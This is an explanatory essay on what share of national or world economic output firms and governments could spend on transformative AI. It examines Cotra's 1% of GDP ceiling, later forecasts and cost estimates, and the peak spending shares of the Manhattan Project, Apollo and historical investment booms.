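# How much of national or world output could fund transformative AI, by firms and by governments

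## What does it mean to spend a share of economic output on one project?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what it would cost to build. The most capable AI systems already need data centres full of specialised chips, so forecasting when transformative AI might arrive requires estimating how much a company or a government could spend on it. The sums are large enough that people often state them as a share of a country's yearly output.

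Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI quantitatively in a 2020 draft report on AI forecasting. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra explained that AI counts as transformative if it makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25 or so. Annual growth would rise from roughly 3% to roughly 32%. This definition doesn't specify what the software looks like. Cotra needed a narrower target to forecast a date, and chose the computation needed to train a single model that would cause this change if it were copied and used everywhere.

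The forecast then depends on when that computation becomes affordable. Cotra's estimates of the amount span about 22 orders of magnitude, and even the middle three of the six methods range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations). Whether that amount is affordable depends on the most that anyone would pay. The 2020 report assumed that spending would level off at about 1% of the largest country's output.

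### Measuring output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Only final goods count, to avoid double counting. For example, the price of a loaf of bread already includes the flour the baker bought, so the flour is not counted separately. World output, which some sources call gross world product, is the sum of all countries' GDP.

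The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes forecasts of both twice a year. The American, Chinese and world figures below come from Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the IMF's October 2026 forecasts. The European Union's figure is the combined output of its 27 members.

| Economy | Output in 2026 | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $32.6 trillion | $326 billion |
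| European Union | $22.8 trillion | $228 billion |
| China | $21.6 trillion | $216 billion |
| World | $128 trillion | $1.28 trillion |

One per cent of American GDP is therefore only about a quarter of one per cent of world output.

The choice of year also matters, though less. American GDP in 2025 was $30.77 trillion, the sum of the four quarters in *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. World output that year was $118.2 trillion, according to *IMF全球GDP榜出爐* (2026), from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. So 1% of American GDP was $308 billion in 2025 and is $326 billion in 2026. Gilson (2026), reporting in January on the economist Charles Jones's work on how much to spend on reducing AI risks, put the same 1% at "more than $310 billion". These gaps are small, but they compound. If transformative AI arrived and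 growth reached 32% a year, a fixed sum of money would halve as a share of output every two and a half years.

These figures convert local currencies into dollars at market exchange rates. The alternative, purchasing power parity, adjusts for price differences between countries. It raises the EU's 2026 output to $30.9 trillion, and 1% of that to $309 billion. Market rates are probably better for AI, because advanced chips sell on a world market, but they understate how many builders and engineers a low-wage country can hire.

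Market exchange rates also change, and a weaker dollar would raise China's GDP in dollars even if China produced no more than before. The forecasts in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assume that exchange rates, adjusted for inflation, stay at their average for August 2026. The 2026 numbers are also projections. In the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published with the April forecasts, the staff caution readers not to infer from the decimal places that projections are as accurate as past data.

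Dividing a multinational company's worldwide AI spending by American GDP gives a fair idea of scale, but not the share of American output that went into AI. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* (2025) defines American GDP as the value of what labour and property located in the United States produce. If an American company builds a data centre in Norway, the construction work adds to Norway's GDP.

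### Which spending, and over how long?

A project's funding share is its spending in one year divided by the same year's GDP. GDP is measured per year, while people usually quote a project's cost as a total. For example, a project that costs $1 trillion over ten years has a total cost equal to 3.1% of American GDP in 2026. But if it spends $100 billion a year, its annual spending is only 0.31% of 2026 GDP, and that share shrinks as the economy grows. If GDP rose by 5% a year in current dollars, the last $100 billion would be 0.20% of the tenth year's GDP. (For comparison, the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the latest official American release, puts GDP growth at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars and 4.3% after inflation.) Real projects rarely spend evenly, so the share in the peak year can be well above the average.

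Quarterly figures can understate a company's spending as a share of GDP by a factor of four. American statisticians usually state a quarter's GDP at an annual rate, meaning what the country would produce in a full year at that pace, while companies report their quarterly spending without scaling it up. For the second quarter of 2025, GDP at an annual rate was about $30.5 trillion, but the country produced only $7.6 trillion in those three months. A company that spent $30 billion that quarter spent the equivalent of 0.39% of the quarter's output, but dividing by the annual-rate figure gives 0.10%.

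The larger confusion is over what the money pays for. Take an invented AI company with round numbers:

- It owns a cluster of chips that cost $20 billion and will last five years. The final training run, the single computation that produces the finished model, takes up the cluster for three months. That is a twentieth of the cluster's life, so the run costs about $1 billion.
- The whole project also has to pay for failed runs, smaller experiments, data and researchers. It comes to $5 billion, all in one year.
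- The company's capital expenditure, meaning its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is $100 billion that year, mostly to serve customers.
- Four competitors spend as much again each, so the industry's capital expenditure is $500 billion.

These amounts equal 0.003%, 0.015%, 0.31% and 1.5% of American GDP in 2026. A newspaper could fairly describe any of them as the cost of building advanced AI, though the last is 500 times the first. They also overlap, since the cluster's cost contributes to both the project's cost and the capital expenditure, so adding them up would count some spending more than once.

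The $1 billion is the correct accounting cost of the final run, but someone had to raise $20 billion for the cluster before the run could start. A company can spread that cost over five years of other uses, or rent the cluster from an owner who does. A government that built the same cluster only for this project would have to charge the full $20 billion to it.

Cotra's proxy is the narrowest of these measures, since it covers only the cost of one training run. But the definition of transformative AI doesn't require a single model. Cotra told Filan that several specialised models might together transform the economy before anyone could train one model able to do it alone. In that case, the whole industry's spending would be more relevant.

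### What counts as using output?

Popular lists of the world's largest economic entities rank companies alongside countries, but they measure companies by revenue and countries by GDP, which are different quantities. Germany's statistical office, Destatis, defines GDP in *Gross domestic product, current prices* as the sum of the value added by all producers in a country, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. A firm's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other firms.

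A supermarket chain that sells $700 billion of goods a year and pays its suppliers $550 billion would have a value added of $150 billion. Its revenue would match the GDP of a $700 billion economy, even though that economy produces nearly five times as much. The $550 billion is also counted in the suppliers' revenue, and this kind of double counting is why the revenues of all firms add up to far more than GDP. Revenue overstates output much more for a retailer than for a software company that buys little from other firms.

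Statisticians deduct the electricity that a data centre uses during the year, but not long-lived equipment such as its servers, which counts as investment and so as final output. They also do not deduct wear and tear from GDP, which is why it is called "gross". Part of each year's GDP therefore goes to replacing worn-out assets and is not really available for a new project. That part is considerable for AI chips, which age within a few years.

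GDP can also be measured from the buyers' side, as the sum of consumer spending, private investment, government consumption and investment, and exports minus imports. DatasetIQ (2026) reproduces this formula from the official American notes. Because imports are subtracted, AI spending can differ from AI's contribution to GDP. If a company invests $100 billion in data centres and spends $60 billion of that on imported chips, investment rises by $100 billion and imports rise by $60 billion, so GDP rises by $40 billion. The funding share still uses the full $100 billion, because the company has to come up with all of it.

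Pensions are not on the buyers' list because they are transfers. The government takes money from some people and gives it to others, and no output is used up until the recipients buy something. When a pensioner buys groceries, the groceries count as consumer spending. By contrast, a government purchase such as building a data centre uses up steel, electricity and engineers' time that nobody else can then have.

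Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion and its government spends $400 billion, of which $220 billion is transfers, such as pensions, and $180 billion is purchases. Government spending equals 40% of GDP, but the government itself uses only 18% of the country's output. Grants to companies are also transfers. If the state gives an AI company $10 billion and the company spends it on chips, the economy has put $10 billion into AI, but adding the grant to the company's spending would count that money twice and give $20 billion. Buying an existing company or its existing shares also changes ownership without using up output.

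Transfers still matter for funding, because a government that has promised pensions must find the money for them before it can pay for anything new, whether or not the pensions use up output.

### The funding share

Spending of this kind, which a funder must or will make first, is a prior claim. For a government the prior claims include pensions, health care, armed forces and interest; for a firm they include suppliers, wages, taxes and interest. The share of output that one funder can put into one project is then a product of three fractions:

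**Funding share = (funder's resources ÷ GDP) × (fraction free of prior claims) × (fraction of the free part given to one project)**

Suppose the government of that $1,000 billion economy has $300 billion a year to spend, prior claims take up 80% of that, and the government gives a tenth of the rest to one AI project. The funding share is 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.6% of GDP, which is $6 billion. If the government gave the project all the unclaimed money, the share would be 6%.

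The middle fraction is the least certain of the three, because any estimate of what is "free" depends on how much time the funder is assumed to have and how badly it is assumed to want the project. Almost all of a government's budget is committed for the next month, but over ten years a legislature can rewrite most of it if it is willing to risk angering voters.

For a firm, the result should not depend on whether "resources" means revenue or value added, as long as the prior claims match. Say the supermarket chain pays $110 billion in wages, taxes and interest, and puts half of what remains into one project:

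| Resources measured by | Resources ÷ US GDP | Free of prior claims | Given to project | Funding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($700 billion) | 2.14% | 5.7% | 50% | 0.06% |
| Value added ($150 billion) | 0.46% | 26.7% | 50% | 0.06% |

Both rows describe the same $20 billion, but the middle fraction alone makes the chain look almost fully committed in one row and fairly flexible in the other. This matters for any claim that firms can commit more of their resources than states can.

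The chain could never spend 1% of American GDP out of its own income, because its entire value added is less than half of that. But firms and governments can also draw on other people's savings. Both can borrow, for example by selling bonds, and a firm can also sell new shares. Suppose the chain sells $30 billion of bonds and $30 billion of new shares. Its available money rises from $40 billion to $100 billion, or 0.31% of American GDP, without any increase in sales. A young company with no profits can fund a large project this way if enough savers expect it to pay off.

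Raising this money creates costs in later years. At 5% interest, the bonds add $1.5 billion a year to the chain's prior claims, and the chain eventually has to repay the bonds. The new shares require no fixed payments, but they leave the existing owners with a smaller part of any profit.

Borrowing transfers the use of output from savers to the funder without increasing total output. A country can use more than it produces for a time by borrowing abroad and importing chips. The world as a whole has nobody to borrow from, so the data centres it builds in a given year have to come almost entirely out of that year's output.

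## Where does the estimate of one per cent of GDP come from?

Cotra's 1% of GDP is a ceiling on the cost of a single final training run, not of a whole project or industry. The estimate was also provisional. When Cotra asked other researchers for comments in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), most of the work had gone into the forecast's structure, and Cotra called the particular estimates "very much in flux".

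The forecast needs a figure for how much computation a developer could afford in each future year. According to *Grokking bioanchors*, by Epoch AI (a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development), this depends on three trends: algorithms need less computation for the same result, computation gets cheaper, and developers become willing to spend more. These effects multiply, so a developer that spends twice as much, on chips that do twice as much per dollar, with an algorithm that needs half the computation, can do eight times as much.

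For the spending trend, Cotra assumed that:

- the most expensive final training run costs $1 billion in 2025;
- this cost doubles every two years;
- it stops doubling when it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy;
- from then on it grows at the same rate as that economy, 3% a year.

The amounts are in 2020 dollars, so the 3% is growth after inflation.

### When would spending reach the ceiling?

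American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, which makes the ceiling $210 billion in that year. It rises by 3% a year, so in year *t*:

**Cost of the run = $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/2)**

**Ceiling = $210 billion × 1.03^(t − 2020)**

| Year | Cost of the largest run | Ceiling | Run as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $243 billion | 0.004% |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $282 billion | 0.02% |
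| 2035 | $32 billion | $327 billion | 0.10% |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $379 billion | 0.48% |
| 2042 | $362 billion | $402 billion | 0.90% |

One more year of growth at the same rate would raise the cost of the run to $512 billion, above the 2043 ceiling of $414 billion. By the two formulas, the cost and the ceiling are equal at 2042.3, at about $406 billion.

The ceiling matters because spending, one of the three trends that increase effective computation, nearly stops growing once it reaches that level. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. With growth in spending included, effective computation doubles 1.2 to 1.4 times a year before 2042. Afterwards it doubles 0.7 to 0.9 times a year, which is slower by a third or a little more.

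### Working up from what a firm could raise

The $1 billion starting point was already a steep extrapolation. In the draft, which Hadshar quotes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra guessed that the largest unpublished training runs cost $2–8 million in 2020. To reach $1 billion by 2025, the cost had to double about every six months, roughly the recent pace. Cotra thought companies were excited enough about deep learning to pay for runs of a few hundred million dollars, even if the results earned little at first.

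For the years after 2025, Cotra asked how much more a company would pay if it had already trained a $1 billion model and saw a real chance of training a transformative one. The argument has four steps:

1. **Cash.** At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Only a few executives would have to agree to spend it, so a company could find tens of billions fairly quickly.
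2. **Borrowing.** These companies' market values (the price of all their shares) were around ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought a company might be able to borrow 10–50% of its market value for a project like this, which is another $100–500 billion.
3. **Growth.** If AI kept improving, such companies would make up more of the economy and could borrow more. Cotra's guess was that by about 2040 one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a project to train a transformative model.
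4. **The final run's part of the project.** Salaries, data and smaller experiments also cost money. Cotra guessed that the whole project would cost 2–10 times as much as the computation for the final run, and settled on about $100 billion for the run.

The result is very uncertain. Cash and borrowing together come to $150–600 billion before any growth. Dividing that by the ratio of 2–10 leaves $15–300 billion for the run.

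Cotra then worked backwards to the doubling time. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.26 years, which Cotra rounded to two. This rounding raises the cost of the 2040 run from $100 billion to $181 billion. Without it, spending would reach the ceiling in about 2045. Hadshar lists Cotra's input as 2.5 years, apparently to allow for the slowdown near the ceiling. A constant doubling time of 2.5 years would delay the date to 2047.

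On Cotra's growth assumption, American GDP would be about $38 trillion in 2040, so a $100 billion training run would be 0.26% of it. The argument from firms' resources therefore supports spending only about a quarter of the 1% ceiling.

### The ceiling itself

Cotra based the 1% on two American government projects. By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project cost 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, an average of 0.34% a year, and the Apollo programme cost 3.6% over its four peak years, an average of 0.9% a year.

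The Manhattan and Apollo figures are for whole projects, but Cotra applied the 1% to one training run. By Cotra's own ratio, a run that costs 1% of GDP belongs to a project that costs 2–10% of GDP. If the final run took between a tenth and a half of the project's budget, it would cost 0.2–0.9% of a year's GDP for a Manhattan-sized project and 0.4–1.8% for an Apollo-sized one. So 1% is on the generous side. That seems fine for a maximum, but it's a poor central estimate of what anyone will actually spend.

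The cost of the chips is a further difficulty. If a run took up a twentieth of its cluster's life, as with the invented company in the previous section, a run costing 1% of American GDP in 2026 would need a $6.5 trillion cluster, which is a fifth of GDP. Even if the run lasted a full year on chips that last five, the cluster would cost $1.6 trillion. Nobody would finance such a cluster unless the chips could be used profitably for something else afterwards.

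The spending path starts with one company's cash and credit and ends at a limit based on what a state once spent. Cotra's argument doesn't require a government to take over the funding, but a company could reach that limit alone only if it became much larger relative to the economy than any of the four companies was in 2019.

### National or world output?

One early commenter on the draft questioned the choice of a national economy, because the builders of transformative AI may well be multinational corporations, whose fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. In that case, 1% of world output might be the better ceiling. The commenter estimated that this would raise the ceiling by at most two to three doublings, or four to six years of growth at a two-year doubling time.

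Two to three doublings would mean four to eight times as much money. The lower end is about right, since world output in 2026 is 3.9 times American GDP. The commenter also considered a divided world in which American companies do business everywhere except China. World output without China is $106 trillion, or 3.3 times American GDP.

Cotra considered using world output, but would then have wanted a smaller percentage. Even with more globalised companies, Cotra expected coordination to be weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation. National GDP also had more precedents for comparison. Cotra remained quite unsure about the choice and suggested, as an alternative, calculating what a rational firm would invest.

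Cotra's reply is convincing for a project that many governments would have to agree on, but less so for a company, which can sell to customers and borrow from savers in fifty countries without those countries having to coordinate. A company's spending is limited by what it can earn and borrow, which neither national nor world output measures directly. The commenter made the related point that companies have no welfare or armed forces to fund, but guessed that the result would still be around 1% of total output.

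The choice of base affects the forecast less than one might expect from the four to six years. With a ceiling four times as high, spending would keep doubling until about 2047, when a single run would cost around $1.8 trillion. The two versions of the forecast are identical until 2042, so the higher ceiling would make no difference before then. After that, it would make a given amount of effective computation affordable at most two to three years sooner, because cheaper chips and better algorithms would provide the same fourfold gain in that time.

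### How did the forecasts fare?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks forecast those risks and answered related questions. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. One question was how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs.

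Their median for 2024 was $35 million. From their medians for 2024 and 2050, Hadshar derived a doubling time of 8.4 years, which puts the largest run of 2050 at only about $300 million. When Hadshar fed the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to around 2090, and the doubling time of spending was the largest single cause. (The superforecasters themselves thought transformative AI even less likely than that.)

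Many of the teams reached such low numbers by starting with current costs and applying a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra started with what companies and states could afford. Some teams pointed out that the cost of the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting costs, and that developers were short of text to train larger models on. Others expected AI systems to become modular, so that total spending could rise a lot while each experiment stayed small. Arguments for higher numbers included a possible national or international megaproject and a possible AI-driven economic boom, which would remove any fixed ceiling on spending.

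The forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2023 the most expensive training run to date had cost more than their median forecast for 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate. Cotra had also become more cautious, writing in August 2022 that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely after technology shares fell.

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) tests Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data. The discussion below the update includes an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. That is 40% of Cotra's $1 billion, more than the $300 million Cotra gave as a conservative forecast, and over eleven times the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024.

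Cotra did worse on the growth rate. Doubling every two years means growth of 1.41 times a year, while Epoch AI's data show spending on training growing about 2.5 times a year. Here is what each trend implies if it continues unchanged while American GDP grows by 3% a year:

| Forecast or trend | Largest run | Growth per year | Reaches 1% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | 1.41 times | 2042 |
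| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million in 2024 | 1.09 times | about 2190 |
| Epoch AI's earlier extrapolation | $380 million in 2025 | 1.58 times | 2040 |
| GPT-4.5 estimate with the growth rate Crox used | $400 million in 2025 | 2.5 times | 2032 |

The third row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which projects that the cost of the largest training run will pass $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. Its central date is close to Cotra's because it starts from a lower cost but assumes faster growth.

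The 2032 date in the last row is an extrapolation that Crox explicitly doesn't accept. Crox expects growth to continue at the current pace only until around 2030. After that, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres to train its next models, and about as much again to serve them to customers. Crox thinks companies are unlikely to spend that much unless AI already seems very close to automating all cognitive work, so in the update, growth in computation slows from 2025 onwards. This limit is less rigid than Cotra's, because it depends on how good the models are by then rather than on a fixed percentage.

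If spending has kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year since GPT-4.5, the cost of the largest training run overtook Cotra's forecast during 2026 and is now about $2 billion. The forecast, which was too high for 2025, will therefore probably be too low for the rest of the decade.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that both Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close" on willingness to spend. It attributes Cotra's late date mostly to algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. The judgement on spending is fair for Cotra's 2025 figure, which was within a factor of three after five years of very rapid growth, but too generous for the two-year doubling time. Doubling every two years, or growth of 1.41 times a year, multiplies spending by 6 over five years, whereas growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by 98.

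### Why industry spending cannot test the ceiling

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies had capital expenditure of $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice that in 2026. The 2025 figure is 1.2% of that year's American GDP, and the 2026 figure would be 2.3%. These figures alone do not show that spending passed Cotra's ceiling 17 years early.

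But the 1% ceiling is for a single training run, and most of the equipment that the five companies bought will do other things, such as answering customers' queries and running ordinary cloud services. GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, or 0.0013% of American GDP in 2025, so the cost of a run would have to rise about 770-fold to reach 1%.

Industry spending could also fall by half without showing that 1% was too high. The estimate is a ceiling on spending for a single training run, so only a run that cost more would disprove it, and none has come close. Cotra's forecast assumed that the developer had a real prospect of training a transformative model. Low spending by companies that don't see that prospect is weak evidence of the most they would pay if they did.

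The figures for projects and developers are more informative, because they can be compared with Cotra's guess that a project costs 2–10 times its final run. *Report on Frontier Model Training* (2023) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars in total, based partly on leaks that OpenAI spent more than $400 million on computation and data in 2022. Epoch AI estimated that the training run cost about $50 million, so the whole project would have cost about ten times as much, the top of Cotra's range. More recently, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says that developing a leading model costs billions of dollars. This figure also covers the whole development, so it doesn't show that any single run has cost billions.

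The gap is wider when all of a developer's computing is counted. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, according to the discussion under Crox's update, which is more than 17 times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. Much of that money went to serving users or training other models, so the total isn't a project cost in Cotra's sense. Still, at the same ratio, a developer whose largest run cost 1% of American GDP would spend over 17% of GDP a year on computing. To get near the ceiling, a developer would have to concentrate far more of its computing on one run than OpenAI did.

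Industry spending provides a rough check on how much money firms can raise. Cotra guessed in 2020 that a single company could put hundreds of billions of dollars into one project by about 2040. The five companies' capital expenditure averaged $76 billion each in 2025, and will average about $150 billion in 2026 if the forecasts are right. This money is spread across many things, but the totals are already close to what Cotra expected around 2040.

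## What share of output did the largest past projects take?

Cotra based the 1% ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Estimates for the Manhattan Project at its peak are 0.4%, 0.5% or 0.9% of American GDP, and those for Apollo are 0.4% or 0.8%. Most of the disagreement is about which spending to count and which GDP to divide it by.

### The Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project with federal money from 1942 to 1946. The Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost through 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives $2.2 billion through 1946.

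The Manhattan Project took 0.43% of American GDP in 1944, its peak year. Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day that year, or $915 million in total. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables* gives American GDP as $209.0 billion for fiscal 1944 and $221.4 billion for fiscal 1945. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so calendar 1944 falls half in each, and its GDP was about $215 billion.

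The 0.9% figure for the Manhattan Project compares several years of spending with one year of output. It comes from a table of historical projects by the venture capitalist Tunguz, who describes it as spending in the peak year, 1945. But the table also lists the spending as $36 billion in 2025 dollars, which is about $2 billion in 1945 dollars, the cost of the whole project. That $2 billion was 0.90% of GDP in fiscal 1945.

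The 0.5% figure probably comes from dividing the correct spending by a GDP that is too small. Spending of $915 million is 0.52% of the $175 billion that Tunguz uses for 1944 GDP, and 0.51% of GDP in fiscal 1943.

The sources also disagree about the peak year, which the Congressional Research Service gives as 1946 and the Brookings Institution as 1944. The 1946 date is almost certainly wrong, because the two cost totals leave only about $0.3 billion for that year. The error hardly affects the share, since $915 million is still 0.41% of GDP in fiscal 1946.

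### Apollo, or all of NASA?

Congress funded Apollo through the space agency NASA from fiscal 1960 to 1973. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* reconstructs each year's cost from NASA's budget documents, for a total of $25.8 billion including buildings, salaries and the tracking network. The Congressional Research Service uses an older total of $19.4 billion, which covers little of that supporting spending.

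| Fiscal year | Apollo spending | US GDP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | $3.17 billion | $642.3 billion | 0.49% |
| 1965 | $3.20 billion | $688.2 billion | 0.46% |
| 1966 | $3.33 billion | $757.2 billion | 0.44% |
| 1967 | $3.38 billion | $811.7 billion | 0.42% |

Apollo's spending in dollars peaked in fiscal 1967, but its share of GDP peaked in fiscal 1964, because the economy was growing faster than the programme. The amounts are what NASA contracted to pay in each year, and it made the payments somewhat later. The commonly cited figure of 0.4% of GDP comes from the Congressional Research Service, which divides $3.0 billion by the GDP of fiscal 1966.

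The 0.8% figure counts all of NASA's spending, as Berg and Ho (2025) state in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, and other figures support this. The Congressional Research Service reports that Apollo's $3.0 billion was 2.2% of federal spending in 1966, which implies total federal spending of about $136 billion. CBS News' *Apollo 11* puts NASA's share at roughly 4.4%, which is about $6.0 billion, or 0.79% of GDP.

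The Congressional Research Service understates NASA's 1966 budget at $4.5 billion, which would be 0.59% of GDP. The figure comes from an official NASA chronology, and Dreier found that the chronology's totals leave out construction and overhead.

Both figures are therefore correct, 0.4% for Apollo and 0.8% for all of NASA. Apollo is the better comparison for a single AI project, because NASA also paid for science satellites and aircraft research. One could reasonably add the Gemini flights and the robotic Moon probes, which prepared the way for Apollo. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, including them raises the fourteen-year cost from $25.8 billion to $28 billion, out of NASA's total of $49.4 billion.

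Cotra's figures for both projects look too high. In Dreier's data, Apollo's four peak years add up to 1.8% of a year's GDP, half of Cotra's 3.6%, and even all fourteen years add up to only 3.3%. The Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion was 1.0% of GDP in fiscal 1945, compared with Cotra's 1.7%. Neither project took more than half a per cent of GDP in any year, so the 1% ceiling is about twice their peak annual share.

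Dreier calculates that Apollo cost $264 billion in 2019 dollars, but that the United States would have had to spend $641 billion to devote the same share of its 2019 GDP to the programme. The second figure is higher because it accounts for real economic growth as well as inflation.

### One project or many?

Railways, roads, telecoms and housing have all taken larger shares of output than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. The table shows each one's share in its peak year.

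| Spending | Peak year | Share of GDP | Who paid | Period | One project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1944 | 0.43% | US government | 1942–46 | Yes |
| Apollo | Fiscal 1964 | 0.49% | US government | 1960–73 | Yes |
| US telecoms | 2000 | 1.2% | Private companies, largely with borrowed money | Late 1990s to 2001 | No, many companies' networks |
| US roads, including the interstate highways | 1964 | 2.0% | Federal, state and local governments | Interstates: from 1956, over more than three decades | No, many roads |
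| US railways | 1870 | 6.0% | Private companies, with help from government land grants | Boom from 1865 to 1873 | No, many companies' lines |
| US housing | 2005 | About 6.6% | Households and builders, mostly with mortgages and loans | Boom in the early 2000s | No, millions of buildings |
| British railways | 1847 | About 7% | Private companies' shareholders | Mid-1840s to about 1850 | No, hundreds of lines |

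The lower rows are rougher than the upper two. The telecoms, road and American railway figures come from Tunguz, whose share for the Manhattan Project was double the correct figure. Nobody compiled modern national accounts in the 19th century, so both railway shares depend on GDP estimates that historians made much later. The housing figure is residential investment in the official American accounts.

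Tunguz's figure of 2% of GDP for "Interstate Highways" almost certainly covers all roads. In fiscal 1964, 2% of GDP was about $13 billion. The federal government's final estimate for the entire interstate system was $129 billion, which would have been paid off in ten years at that rate, but construction took more than three decades. Spread over 35 years, the cost averages $3.7 billion a year, or about 0.6% of 1964 GDP, so the interstates alone probably took a share similar to Apollo's.

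In the table, single state projects stayed below 1% of GDP, while private booms reached several per cent. This doesn't show that private investors can mobilise more of an economy than a government can, because the private rows add up many separate projects, while the Manhattan and Apollo rows contain one each. The British Parliament authorised more than 250 railway schemes in 1846. If 250 lines had split 7% of GDP equally, each would have taken 0.03%, far less than the Manhattan Project.

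Government spending also passes 1% of GDP when many projects are added together, as the road figure shows. *What you should know about megaprojects and why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) estimates that the world's very large projects together cost about 8% of world output a year. So the number of projects in each row explains the pattern better than who paid for them. No private company in any of the booms put 1% of a large country's GDP into a single project.

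Many small projects can add up to a large share partly because nobody has to approve the total. A railway could open and charge fares even if the company planning the next line went bankrupt, so investors could judge each line separately. A Moon rocket, by contrast, is worth very little until it is finished. The government was also the only customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so neither project could attract investors who hoped to earn their money back from sales.

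Another problem with reading these shares as the size of a boom is that they can include normal spending. US residential investment of 4–5% of GDP is fairly ordinary, and the housing boom added perhaps two percentage points to that. Telecoms companies and road builders also have normal levels of spending, whereas almost everything the Manhattan Project spent was new.

The booms are a reasonable comparison for the whole AI industry's capital expenditure, but the Manhattan Project and Apollo are better ones for a single developer's attempt to build a transformative system.

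### Do past shares reveal a ceiling?

The funder of a finished project was willing to pay at least what it cost. That cost shows the most the funder would have paid only if the project ran out of money or came close.

The Manhattan Project doesn't seem to have come close to the limit of what the government would fund. When President Roosevelt approved the full effort, the science administrator Vannevar Bush guessed that it would cost $400 million. The final bill was five times that, and the project got the extra money without much difficulty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. Roosevelt paid for the early work from special funds so that Bush wouldn't have to defend it before Congress. In February 1944, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the project gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls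 essentially a "blank check".

The Army also paid for huge plants for two methods of enriching uranium, because nobody knew which would work best at scale. Wellerstein reports that these plants made up 52% of the project's cost. A project near the limit of its funding would probably have had to choose one method. More than 40% of American GDP went to defence in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020), so the bomb took only about a hundredth of defence spending. The government could have spent several times as much on it if there had been a good reason to.

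In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas argue that even if the United States had spent 4% or 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935. Physicists hadn't yet discovered fission, and nobody could have divided the problem into parts for engineers. On this view, a project's share of GDP depends on how advanced the science is as well as on how much the funder can afford, so a low share in the past is weak evidence about what a government would spend once it had a clear plan.

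Apollo is better evidence for a limit on how long high spending can last. The Planetary Society writes that the programme had the money it needed when it needed it, but also that the spending "proved unsustainable". NASA's budget started to fall in the mid-1960s, several years before the first landing. Some of that fall was normal, since designing and testing spacecraft costs more than flying them. But no other programme of similar size took Apollo's place, and NASA's whole budget shrank. This suggests that the US could maintain political support for spending around 0.8% of GDP on space for a few years in peacetime, but not for decades. We can infer little from it about a short, urgent project.

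The American economy is now much larger, so what the country could afford doesn't explain the change. The United States is again trying to land people on the Moon, through its Artemis programme. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, compared with a projected total of about $105 billion for Artemis. The goal is similar, but in the 1960s the government was racing the Soviet Union. These shares therefore seem to depend more on how badly a government wanted something than on how much it could have paid.

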